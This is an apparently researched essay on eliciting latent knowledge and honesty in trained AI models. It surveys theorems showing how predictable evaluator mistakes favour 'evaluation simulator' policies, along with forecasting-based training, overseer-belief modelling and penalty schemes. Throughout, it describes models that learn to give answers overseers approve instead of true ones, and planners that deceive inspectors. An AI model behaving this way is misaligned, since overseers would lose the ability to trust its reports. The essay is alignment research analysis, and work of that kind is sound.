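Arguments from description length depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Friedl and colleagues avoid those numbers by asking what training feedback guarantees about a model that scores as well as possible. They prove that predictable mistakes in the feedback reward dishonest answers, and that even flawless feedback can't guarantee an honest model. The proofs assume conditions that real training only partly meets.

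### The diagram behind the theorems

The proofs use *causal influence diagrams*, which show what causes what when someone makes a decision. Circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for decisions, and diamonds for the score the decision-maker tries to maximize. An arrow from one circle to another means the first fact influences the second. An arrow from a circle to a square means the decision-maker sees that fact before deciding. Each diagram comes with probabilities for every fact, given the facts that point to it.

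In the code example, Y is whether a piece of code is correct, D is the model's answer, and E is the engineer's verdict. The score U is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. Facts with an arrow into D are *observable* for the model when it answers, and all other facts are latent. Likewise, facts with an arrow into E are observable for the engineer. If the program is so short that the engineer can try every input, an arrow runs from Y to E. If the program contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, that arrow is missing, and the score can reflect Y only through what the engineer infers from the code.

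Overseers can sometimes find a way to observe a latent fact. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in September 1846. Better instruments could likewise make some uncheckable questions checkable, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that overseers will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

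The diagram represents new conditions as changes to the probabilities of some facts, and the effects spread along the arrows. An *agent* is a rule that assigns a policy to every such change. It is *robustly capable* if the assigned policy always has the highest possible expected score. Suppose a weather station's wind gauge jams and reports no wind. If the score depends on the real wind, a robustly capable weather reporter that has learned of the fault stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from its other measurements.

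Writing the definition of honesty in symbols takes two sets of probabilities, the true ones and the agent's own. Let x be everything the agent observes. The answer y to a question about Y is honest if

P_agent(Y = y | x) ≥ P_agent(Y = y′ | x) for every possible value y′.

This definition treats a question as a request for a best guess, so if a model is 51 percent sure the code works, "correct" is an honest answer. An agent counts as honest only if all its answers pass this test under every change in conditions.

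### When honest answers are true answers

The naive strategy is to reward truth in the hope of producing honesty. Theorem 4.1 shows that if the agent's observations determine the value of Y, then above some level of capability, a policy for answering questions about Y is honest if and only if it is truthful.

Suppose that for every x that can occur, some value y has P_true(Y = y | x) = 1. Let the *regret* δ be the best possible expected score minus the agent's expected score. Then there is a threshold δ₀ > 0 such that any agent whose regret stays below δ₀ under all the relevant changes considers the true value of Y the most probable.

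The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of this paper's co-authors. They showed that an agent can adapt well to many changes only if it has learned what causes what, and that its probabilities then differ from the true ones by at most cδ, for some constant c. The agent therefore gives the true value a probability of at least 1 − cδ and any other value at most cδ. If cδ is below 1/2, the true value is the agent's best guess.

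Friedl and colleagues illustrate the two conditions with football referees. One referee trusts linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. When they are wrong, so is he, although he is honest and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he believes they have taken bribes and overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but he gets the call wrong because he has a bad model of the world.

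The condition on the agent's observations is strict. Friedl and colleagues require that the most likely value is almost always the true one, and they prove that this is equivalent to the observations giving that value probability 1. Linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time don't meet this condition. Most questions about what someone is thinking don't meet it either, because they leave some doubt even for a very capable observer. The constant c also grows with the number of facts that influence Y, so the guarantee requires a smaller regret in a more complicated world, and the theorem doesn't specify how small.

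Suppose a referee earns a reward for every call that an infallible video review confirms. Even when he is unsure, he maximizes his expected reward by making the call he thinks is most likely correct. Training that scores answers against the truth likewise rewards honesty wherever the scorers know the truth.

### Flawless feedback

The difficulty is that a different goal can earn the same scores. Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let S be the set of conditions available in training. The training environment is ambiguous between two scoring rules U and W if

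Best(U, σ) = Best(W, σ) for every σ in S,

where Best(U, σ) is the set of policies with the highest expected score by rule U under conditions σ. In the code example, U could reward correct answers and W agreement with the engineer, provided the engineer makes no mistakes on S.

Lemma 1 assumes that training may output any agent that is optimal on S, and that under some conditions outside S, every policy that is best by W does very badly by U. It follows that training may output an agent that pursues W under those conditions. The proof takes an agent that is optimal by W under all conditions. On S it is also optimal by U, so it is one of the agents that training may output. Outside S it remains fully competent, but at the wrong task. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, to distinguish it from a loss of skill.

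Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to overseers. If the evaluator makes no mistakes on S but makes some under other conditions, and training does not distinguish between agents that are optimal on S, then training may produce the evaluation simulator, which follows the approval-prediction policy. Suppose a model is trained only on code that the engineer labels correctly, and is later given a program with a well-hidden bug. The model assigns a 95 percent probability to the program being faulty and a 90 percent probability to the engineer passing it. An honest agent would answer "incorrect" and an evaluation simulator would answer "correct", though both fit all the training labels.

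The premise about the evaluator is easy to satisfy, since every human evaluator makes mistakes under some conditions. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the premise of indifference.

### What the impossibility assumes

Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Given this definition, the theorem follows almost entirely from the fact that an evaluation simulator gets a perfect training score. The same reasoning shows that training may output an honest agent. If the training data contain no code written on a Sunday, it also shows that training may output an agent that is honest except about such code.

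The theorem therefore establishes a possibility but not how likely it is. It would hold whether one training run in a billion produced an evaluation simulator or nearly all of them did. It also does not show which policy is simpler, because the formal model does not assign lengths to policies or represent how gradient descent gets from one policy to another.

The theorem covers only indifferent strategies, but Friedl and colleagues claim more broadly in their abstract that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. A strategy can depend only on behaviour without being indifferent. Gradient descent, for example, can compute its loss from answers alone and still favour some policies over others. Such a method might always find the honest policy, but nobody could prove this from the feedback alone. Indifference also partly describes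 what developers know, so the premise could stop holding if they learned more about a method's inductive bias, even if the method stayed the same.

Real models also fall short of optimal behaviour, but when the feedback is flawless, this does little to distinguish an honest model from an evaluation simulator. A simulator that makes a few errors fits the training labels as well as an honest model that makes the same errors.

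Assuming that the agent and the developers share the same variables leaves out more of the original problem. In Christiano's arguments, the accurate-prediction policy is complicated because it requires translation, which an agent that shares the developers' variables does not need. Dropping this assumption would not help the naive training strategy, since correct labels would still fit both policies.

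Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that an answer affects only the score. The SmartVault violates this assumption if the search procedure uses the reporter's answers to choose a plan. Theorem 5.2 does not depend on it.

### Predictable mistakes

Theorem 5.1 covers feedback that contains mistakes, and its conclusion is stronger. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, for some question about Y under some training conditions,

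the value y that maximizes P_true(E = y | x) differs from the value y that maximizes P_true(Y = y | x).

An evaluator's mistake is learnable if someone who sees what the agent sees and knows the true probabilities would expect the evaluator to give one verdict and a different answer to be true. Under the theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator.

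Suppose the program with the hidden bug now appears in training. The agent scores 1 for matching the engineer's verdict, so "correct" scores 0.9 on average and "incorrect" scores 0.1. An optimal agent must answer "correct", even though it is 95 percent confident that the program is faulty. This argument does not depend on indifference, because the honest answer scores worse.

An agent counts as honest here only if every answer it gives is honest, so a single learnable mistake by the engineer is enough to make all optimal agents dishonest. The proof shows that these agents give the engineer's answer where the engineer errs predictably in training. An agent could copy those predictable mistakes under the training conditions, give its own best estimate everywhere else, and still be optimal in training. To conclude that it predicts approval on every question, we have to assume that it maximizes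 agreement with the evaluator even under conditions it never trained on.

The requirement that the model behave optimally also matters more with flawed feedback than with flawless feedback. If predictable mistakes affect one training question in a thousand, an honest model loses at most a thousandth of the available score. A model whose average score is 0.1 percent below the maximum could therefore be honest on every question.

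If the engineer instead mislabels one program in ten at random, the true verdict on any program is still the most probable one, so honest answers remain optimal. Friedl and colleagues distinguish these noisy mistakes, which may leave the incentive for honesty intact, from systematic ones that an agent can learn to exploit. When there are two possible answers, a mistake is learnable only if it is more likely than the right verdict. An engineer who misses a certain kind of bug 30 percent of the time makes no learnable mistake in this sense.

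### The price of a mistake in bits

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues write that any human mistake makes the learning process prefer the human simulator. That is true of a predictable mistake if training compares only losses. If training also favours short policies, one mistake may not be enough. A *two-part code* puts both considerations on one scale by adding the length of the policy to its misfit with the data:

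total bits = length of policy + sum over labels of −log₂ P(label | policy).

A label the policy predicts with certainty adds nothing to the policy's total, and a label it gives a probability of 1/32 adds 5 bits. The policy with the smaller total is more probable under a simplicity prior.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the accurate-prediction policy is 9,000 bits shorter, the reverse of Christiano's example, but gives each predictable mistake a probability of only 1/32. The approval-prediction policy expects these mistakes and loses almost nothing on them. After m mistakes, the accurate policy's lead is

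9,000 − 5m bits.

Accurate prediction's lead reaches zero at m = 1,800, and approval prediction is ahead from the next mistake on. Each further mistake multiplies the odds in its favour by 32. The calculation omits a smaller loss of about 0.046 bits on every correct label, which a policy incurs by reserving a probability of 1/32 for mistakes. If one label in 32 is wrong and approval prediction loses nothing on any label, including this loss lowers the break-even point to about 1,400 mistakes.

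When mistakes are random, neither policy can predict which labels will be wrong. Both do best by assigning the same small probability of error to every label, so they lose the same number of bits, and the lead stays at 9,000 bits no matter how many mistakes there are.

The bug that the engineer misses 30 percent of the time falls between these cases. An approval predictor that gives the wrong label a probability of 30 percent loses an average of 0.88 bits on each program with this bug, while an accurate policy that gives it a probability of only 1/32 loses 1.53. The difference of 0.65 bits would cancel the accurate policy's 9,000-bit lead after about 13,800 such programs. Training that scores probabilities can therefore favour approval prediction even where Theorem 5.1 does not apply, because the theorem covers only training that scores the agent's best guess.

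Counting mistakes is not enough, however, because training can also find a compromise. Suppose all the predictable mistakes occur because the engineer never notices bugs that appear only when two parts of a program run in an unlucky order. A rule to mark such programs "correct" might add 500 bits to the accurate policy. The rule saves as many bits as it adds after 100 mistakes, and the combined policy stays 8,500 bits shorter than approval prediction however many more mistakes of that kind occur. Closing the full 9,000-bit gap would take 18 kinds of mistake, each needing its own 500-bit rule. A model may therefore learn a few false answers from a few consistent blind spots, but if the predictable errors are varied enough, a general model of the engineer becomes the shorter option.

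### Modelling what the overseer believes

Friedl and colleagues assume that their evaluator reasons with the true probabilities, an assumption they call overly optimistic. Real overseers also misunderstand what they see. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) ask whether developers could correct for this by modelling what the overseer believes. They cite a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows that the evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball can take their approval as evidence that grasping is good, without rewarding the robot for only appearing to grasp it.

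Lang and Forré want to recover what people value, which is a different task from training an honest reporter, but the same kind of mistaken approval causes the trouble. They describe each piece of behaviour by the strengths of its features. Let λᵢ be the true strength of feature i, εᵢ the strength the evaluator believes it has, and Rᵢ the value the evaluator places on it. Then

true value = Σ λᵢRᵢ, while feedback = Σ εᵢRᵢ.

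The developers are assumed to know the feedback and both sets of strengths, and they have to work out the values R. The *ambiguity* is what they can't determine. It arises when other values would produce the same feedback on everything the evaluator saw but would change the true value of some behaviour. It vanishes if each possible behaviour's true features are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed were present in the examples.

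Lang and Forré show this with an evaluator who reviews blocks of code. The table gives the feature strengths the evaluator believes each block has. The feedback column is an added illustration that assumes values of −10 for a security vulnerability, −3 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 5 for validity.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
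| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Block E contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. If the developers have feedback only on blocks B to E, the vulnerability column is all zeros, and the feedback fits any value for vulnerabilities, even a positive one. Adding block A, where the evaluator notices the vulnerability, removes the ambiguity. The only difference the evaluator sees between A and E is the vulnerability, so it must be worth −10, the gap between their scores. The developers can then work out that block E is really worth −5, although the evaluator gave it 5.

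Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, makes no such correction. In Lang and Forré's framework, it treats the evaluator's beliefs as accurate, so it recovers what the evaluator rates highly rather than what the evaluator values. A model trained toward that target has the incentive that Theorem 5.1 describes.

Lang and Forré prove that developers don't need to know an evaluator's beliefs exactly, which they never will. A broader model of the evaluator is enough if it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the exact model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity. Broader models are more likely to include the exact one, but they also tend to leave more ambiguity.

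In practice, they suggest using the internal representation of a very capable AI model in place of the true features. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, they would either prompt the same model to think like a typical human evaluator or use an earlier, weaker version of it. They had not tested the proposal, and they called modelling the evaluator's beliefs its most speculative part, because a model may imitate a person in its outputs without changing its internal representation.

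This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because it relies on assumptions as well as feedback. Lang and Forré assume that value is a weighted sum of features and that developers have an adequate model of the evaluator's beliefs, which rules out alternatives that feedback alone would leave open. The same test applies to the naive training strategy, where people judge only behaviour they understand. In this framework, such training recovers the true values if the examples are varied enough.

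That variety can be impossible to achieve if the AI model also represents its overseers. Suppose its internal features include both "this code has a vulnerability" and "the evaluator notices a vulnerability". The two features have the same strength in every block the evaluator understands. They also match in the evaluator's beliefs about block E, since someone who thinks there is no vulnerability also thinks they have noticed none. In reality, block E has a strength of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second, and no weighted sum of matching pairs can produce that combination. The feedback therefore fits an evaluator who dislikes noticing vulnerabilities just as well as one who dislikes the vulnerabilities themselves. Lang and Forré's framework lets developers rule out the first possibility in advance by specifying that noticing has no value in itself. To do that with a real model, they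 would first have to find which part of its internal representation stands for noticing.

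## Thought experiments on better training answers

The theorems of Friedl and colleagues do not cover labels that correctly answer questions the ordinary overseer would get wrong. Training on such labels would penalize approval prediction. They could come from people who know more than the overseer, or from waiting to observe the outcome. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of getting them from better-informed people and found a way each could fail.

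### The builder and the breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes its method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a hypothetical world where it might fail, filling in only the details that matter, such as how the predictor reasons and how people answer questions. The builder specifies the reporter that training should find in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead. The builder can then ask for more detail and argue that the scenario is contradictory or implausible. If the scenario holds up, the builder needs a new strategy, but if not, the breaker needs a new scenario.

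The human simulator was the counterexample that defeated the naive training strategy in the first round. To win a round, the breaker has to describe a reporter that gives a clearly wrong answer even though the predictor has the information needed to answer correctly. A reporter that misses a theft because the predictor also failed to detect it doesn't count.

One plausible failure is enough to refute the builder's claim that the strategy works however large the model grows and whatever it learns. Christiano and colleagues set the standard this high because they feared that a method that works on human-level systems could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. They also expected to make faster progress by working through simple cases on paper than by waiting for experiments.

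The game can't show how likely a failure is. A strategy loses whether it fails in one possible world in a million or in nearly all of them. The breaker picks the worlds rather than sampling them, so the number of lost rounds can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Surviving the game is also weak evidence that a strategy works, since it means only that nobody has thought of a counterexample yet. A developer choosing between imperfect methods can still use the game to learn the conditions under which each one fails. Christiano and colleagues thought that even some of the simplest approaches would play a role in a practical attempt to align AI systems.

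### An operator who knows the trick

Suppose a trusted person operates the SmartVault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the labels. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around 9. An observer checks for 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes the diamond is safe. If both picked at random, the observer would check for the one the operator used only 3 times in 100. A reporter that simulates the observer would therefore contradict most of the operator's labels on such thefts, and training would penalize it.

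The breaker responds with a reporter that uses the same concepts as the observer but reasons better. Anyone could follow the operator's trick once it was explained, so a reporter that systematically checks all hundred vulnerabilities will find number 9. Perfect reasoning of this kind would take an impossible amount of computation, so the breaker assumes only that the reporter reasons as well as it can. This reporter then misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor misses it too, and an honest reporter would also be wrong in those cases, so no training example separates the two reporters.

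The two reporters differ when the vault's AI finds an attack that relies on something humans have no concept for. The attack might exploit an unknown property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The honest reporter would mention the tampering, while the other would report that the diamond is safe.

Even the bad reporter would be much better than one that simulates the observer, because it would expose most tricks that people can understand. The counterexample matters for systems that represent things people have no concepts for.

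### AI assistants that extend human understanding

People can learn new concepts by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". AI assistants might speed this up enough for people to keep pace with the predictor. An operator who had learned the new transistor physics could then stage thefts that use it and label them correctly. A reporter limited to the old human concepts would mislabel those thefts.

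The assistants would have to be trustworthy themselves, and debate and amplification are two proposed ways to train them. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants that each handle part of it. Both methods split tasks into smaller pieces until a person can judge the smallest directly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that there might be no safe way to train such assistants, but they assumed for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants honestly describe what they find. Christiano, who had spent some time on the obstacles to debate and amplification, thought the worst difficulties were those that remain even in this optimistic case.

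The remaining difficulty is that science, unlike gradient descent, advances only by changes that people can follow, so there is no reason to expect both to reach the same knowledge with the same effort. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes into which proteins fold, but a future version that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train.

Christiano and colleagues want a solution that takes only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone. Suppose, for illustration, that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, explaining everything it has learned would take 1,000, and the developers can use 10 for explanation. The assistants will then explain only a small part of what the predictor has learned. A reporter that reasons as well as possible using only that part will match every label the assisted operator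 can produce, but will miss a theft that depends on the unexplained part. A developer willing to use the full 1,000 units would avoid this counterexample, so it matters most where developers compete and a rival could deploy the predictor without the explanations.

### Adopting the best-predicting model

If gradient descent finds knowledge more efficiently than science does, people might use a similar search to improve their own picture of the world. *Imitative generalization* applies this idea to the human Bayes net. It trains a model to predict the forecasts a person with AI assistants would make after adopting a given change to the net, then searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts. A person who adopts the net with that change operates the vault and labels the results.

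This is meant to find the best net possible with the available computation, including knowledge that would have taken too many resources to discover through science. Ideally, the new net would add a better account of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged, so that people could still answer questions about them.

The search scores a net only on how well it predicts the footage, so a familiar concept survives only if it improves prediction. In the worst case, the best-scoring net doesn't use the concepts "diamond" and "robber" at all. The person using it can then forecast every frame and still be unable to tell whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*, meaning that the model's categories for describing the world don't match human ones.

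Christiano and colleagues compare receiving a trained net to being given the code of a simulation that contains our whole world, along with the program that turns it into video. Scientists might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out that code themselves. Given the code, people might match its parts to everyday objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they saw it. If so, the developers could train a reporter toward that match. Christiano and colleagues were not satisfied with this hope because they wanted to explain how people would recognize the right match for any net they might receive. Searching for a reporter that merely gives plausible answers could produce the human simulator again.

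They called finding the match *ontology identification* and were unsure whether it made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the best net would usually keep the human concepts, so the counterexample would rarely arise.

### Labels from outcomes

Developers can check a model's answers to some questions without an overseer having to judge them, because the correct answer becomes known later. For example, a model can forecast whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by March, and in March the developers can look up what happened.

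The usual way to grade such forecasts is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the probability they actually believe. One example is the *Brier score*, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true probability given the model's evidence is q, the expected score is

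(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is unavoidable, and the first is zero only when p = q. Suppose the model correctly puts the probability of a ceasefire at 10 percent, while its overseers would say 40 percent. Repeating the overseers' figure adds (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09 to the expected score.

Each question like this one gives accurate prediction an average advantage of 0.33 bits, so about 27,600 of them would cancel the 9,000-bit handicap in Christiano's invented example. Datasets of that size exist. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues generated 52,183 training questions from news articles. Most of those questions would probably show a smaller gap between the model's estimate and an overseer's, or none, but evidence for accurate prediction would keep accumulating wherever there is a predictable gap.

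### A study of resolved forecasts

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-OSS-120B on yes-or-no questions drawn from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One question asked whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50 percent tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model received only news published up to January 15, and a separate system used later articles to determine the answer. Forecast horizons ranged from 7 to 90 days.

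The training set had 7,076 questions and the test set had 965. For each training question, the model wrote eight forecasts with reasoning, and the algorithm then raised the probability of those that scored better than the group's average. The researchers repeated the training with five proper scoring rules. Training on the Brier score lowered the model's average test score from 0.186 to 0.165. Always answering 28.5 percent, the share of test events that happened, would score about 0.204. Training on a logarithmic score gave nearly the same result and reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.110 to 0.043.

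Training with each of the five rules improved the model's forecasts. The study used one model and did only one training run for most of the rules. Three of its authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions. The results show that a model can learn from outcomes without anyone rating its answers, but the study did not test which policy the model would follow on questions that people do rate.

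Training on outcomes also penalizes copying people only where the model can predict better than they do. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for news and forecast 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, at several dates before each was settled. On test events, the model's logarithmic score was 0.73 below the market's before training and 0.40 below it afterward. The larger models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, also did worse than the market. A model that could reproduce the market's forecast exactly would therefore have scored higher by repeating it than by giving its own estimate.

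A proper scoring rule can also lose its effect if the training algorithm alters the scores. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, divides each score by the spread of scores within its group, which shrinks the rare but large penalties for confident mistakes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found that a model trained this way put 39.3 percent of its forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for a model trained without the division. The model trained with the division gave a probability of exactly zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, although it wrote in its reasoning only that this was extremely unlikely. Ye and colleagues later found that removing the division improved the probabilities but did not significantly change how often the model's top choice was right.

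### Questions that outcomes don't settle

Many questions, such as what Bob was thinking last Tuesday, never get a definite answer, and training sets contain only questions with a clear public answer. Chandak and colleagues discarded 60 percent of the questions they generated at the first check, most often because the source article did not clearly settle the answer. They also left out long written forecasts because it was unclear how to grade them.

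Honest forecasting might carry over to questions without outcomes, but a model could also forecast honestly and tell overseers what they already believe about everything else. If training includes both kinds of question, it doesn't penalize this mixed policy. The policy may not even need a special rule to tell the two kinds apart, because the version of approval prediction that predicts the recorded label already predicts the real outcome for a forecast and the overseer's opinion for other questions. Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasts made a model's stated confidence more accurate on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. Those tests have answer keys, though, so the finding doesn't establish that the improvement extends to questions that can't be checked.

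Training a model on forecasts of distant events would normally mean waiting for the outcomes. Developers avoid the wait by using events that have already happened but are too recent for the model to know about. This works only for forecasts that look no further ahead than the gap between the model's knowledge and the present. For events up to 2028, Chandak and colleagues could check only whether forecasts were consistent with one another. A measure of how much a bettor could gain from contradictions between the forecasts improved by 44 percent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed such tests for cases where nobody knows the right answer. A model fails if it gives an event a 70 percent chance of happening and a 60 percent chance of not happening. But it can pass while repeating its overseers' false belief, as long as it gives, for example, 90 percent to the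 belief and 10 percent to its opposite.

The record of an outcome can also be wrong. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to determine from later news what had happened. They discarded unclear cases and argued that any remaining errors only add noise, because the second model is never shown the forecasts. That is right if the errors are random, but if the second model consistently records official denials as true, the forecaster can learn to predict denials, even without any contact between the two models. This would be a learnable mistake in the sense of Friedl and colleagues.

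The same problem arises in the vault. Suppose the owner plans an inspection next month, and the model assigns an 80 percent chance to a thief taking the diamond before then. It also estimates that three-quarters of thefts would involve a replica good enough to fool the inspector. The chance that the inspection records a theft is therefore 20 percent, and a model scored against the inspection report does best by answering "20 percent" when asked how likely a theft is. A better inspection would narrow the gap, but an AI system that searches for plans with good recorded outcomes may favour ones that deceive the inspector.

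### Using a model that only predicts observations

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) asks what people could safely do with a predictor of this kind if ELK remains unsolved. Hubinger and colleagues agree that choosing plans by their predicted footage would probably require access to the predictor's hidden knowledge, but planning is only one use. They regard a language model as a predictor whose "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet. A user *conditions* the model by supplying an observation, and the model infers what sort of world would produce it and predicts what else the camera would show there. For example, given an observation of a researcher starting a project, the model could predict the results a year later, which requires modelling the work in between.

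Their main proposal is to have the model predict useful work by people, such as research on AI safety. They believe that prediction, because it is so simple, is the easiest objective they know of for developers to actually instill in a model. The reuse argument gives this view some support, because predicting what the camera will record requires no translation into human concepts. But this benefit comes from no longer asking the model to say what is true.

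One limit Hubinger and colleagues describe is that a user can condition a model on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being in the vault. The same limit applies to text. They asked a version of GPT-3.5 to continue a document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution existed. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, it wrote a report presented as a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt or just its prediction of what a document with that title would contain.

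A model trained on past text may also fail to predict the future. Asked about "research from 2050", it might predict text written today that claims to come from 2050. An older GPT-3.5 model often labelled newspaper articles inauthentic when they carried a date after 2022, even if it had labelled the same text authentic with an earlier date. Training on text in date order might help, but the model would then mostly be trained to predict a short time ahead, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure that this would extend to longer horizons.

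Hubinger and colleagues think the most serious danger is that the model predicts the output of another AI system without the user knowing. Many such systems may exist in the future, some of them hostile, and a model that accurately predicts a hostile system's writing will produce hostile text. Asking only about the present doesn't remove the danger. A full solution to AI alignment appearing today would be so surprising that the model might attribute it to a malign superintelligence trying to trick people. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want users to supply observations that make a human author the most likely explanation. They expect the approach to reach only human-level or slightly superhuman abilities.

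## Thought experiments on penalties that favour the accurate policy

Better training labels did not rule out every bad reporter, so Christiano and colleagues also looked for ways to choose between reporters that give the same answers in training. A *regularizer* is a penalty that developers add to the loss, based on how a model computes its answers rather than on what the answers are. Training then minimizes

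loss on the training answers + λ × penalty,

where λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts. If the labels contain no mistakes, an accurate reporter and an approval predictor have the same loss. The one with the smaller penalty then wins, however small λ is. The developers therefore need to find some feature of the computation that costs the approval predictor more. Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties in their builder and breaker game and found a counterexample to each, though some of the counterexamples need much stronger assumptions than others.

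### Complexity and the Game of Life

The simplest candidate is a penalty on complexity, which developers can approximate by penalizing large parameters or stopping training early. The bounded-cost argument implies that this penalty fails if the predictor is so large or so unlike human thinking that translating it takes more bits to specify than imitating a person.

Christiano and colleagues made the failure precise with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead in the next step. In their example, the predictor knows these rules and tracks individual cells. Humans see only the total number of live cells in each large block, and they explain the totals by imagining objects, such as one that has five cells and moves diagonally. They use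 "active" as a catch-all for regions whose totals go up and down at random.

Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a certain object will be at a certain place. An accurate reporter must store the object's exact cell pattern so that it can look for it in the futures the predictor considers possible. If the object spans a million cells, the pattern may take a million entries. An approval predictor works out the block totals and infers which objects a person would imagine. This requires only a description of how the objects behave, which Christiano and colleagues assume grows more slowly than the number of cells. Once the objects are large enough, the approval predictor is shorter. It is also faster, because it works with coarse totals while the accurate reporter compares every cell. The accurate reporter can be very long even though the predictor's own rules fit in one sentence.

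An earlier write-up, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, describes a case where the two policies give different answers. Humans distinguish "still life", which never changes, from "soup", which churns unpredictably. Someone might build a soup that regulates its own cell totals and so looks exactly like still life. If people ask about a protective wall that has turned into this material, the accurate answer is "soup", but they would approve "still life". The write-up compares this to nanotechnology getting through the wall of a room without leaving a visible hole.

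### Computation time

An approval predictor has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, whereas a translator might just look the answer up. This suggests penalizing the time a reporter takes, but that penalty seems to fail in the Game of Life example too. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, a translator might have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question, while the time needed to imitate a person would stay the same.

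But the time stays the same only if the person's reasoning does. The bad reporter that remained after training on a knowledgeable operator's labels reasons as well as it can with human concepts, and it takes longer on harder problems. An accurate reporter can save time by reusing the results of reasoning the predictor has already done to forecast the footage. A larger predictor does more of this reasoning, so the time saved could keep growing along with the time translation takes. This is why Christiano and colleagues thought the counterexample to the time penalty "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones.

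The penalty may not favour the accurate reporter if the training questions are too easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that translation takes a billion steps and a person's reasoning about a typical training question takes a million. The approval predictor then has the lower penalty. If the question instead requires a trillion steps of reasoning that the predictor has already done, the accurate reporter has the lower penalty. Developers would need enough of these harder questions and would have to know the answers.

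A hard question favours the accurate reporter only if the predictor has already worked out the answer. If the camera films an encrypted message, decrypting it could take an impossible amount of computation, but the predictor can't do it either, so the accurate reporter has nothing to look up. A better candidate is a case where an operator exploits one of a hundred known weaknesses in the camera. A policy that predicts approval might have to check all hundred, while the accurate reporter can look up which one matters because the predictor has already worked it out. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a data set that exploits this difference consistently, and they left the search for one to further research.

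The argument also assumes that the predictor does not already forecast what the overseers will say. If the predictor's task requires such a forecast, an approval predictor can look it up, just as an accurate reporter looks up the predictor's information about the diamond. Reusing the predictor's reasoning therefore helps accurate prediction most in systems whose main task has little to do with people.

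### Penalties on what the reporter reads

The predictor computes the predicted footage last. An approval predictor needs that footage because overseers judge by it, while an accurate reporter can use earlier variables that represent the diamond itself. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing a reporter for both its own computation and the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. If the penalty left out the reporter's own computation, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's work without being penalized for it.

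Suppose a robber steals a diamond and hides the theft behind a fake screen, which rips long after he has left. An accurate reporter can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A reporter that predicts approval has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip while people can still see it.

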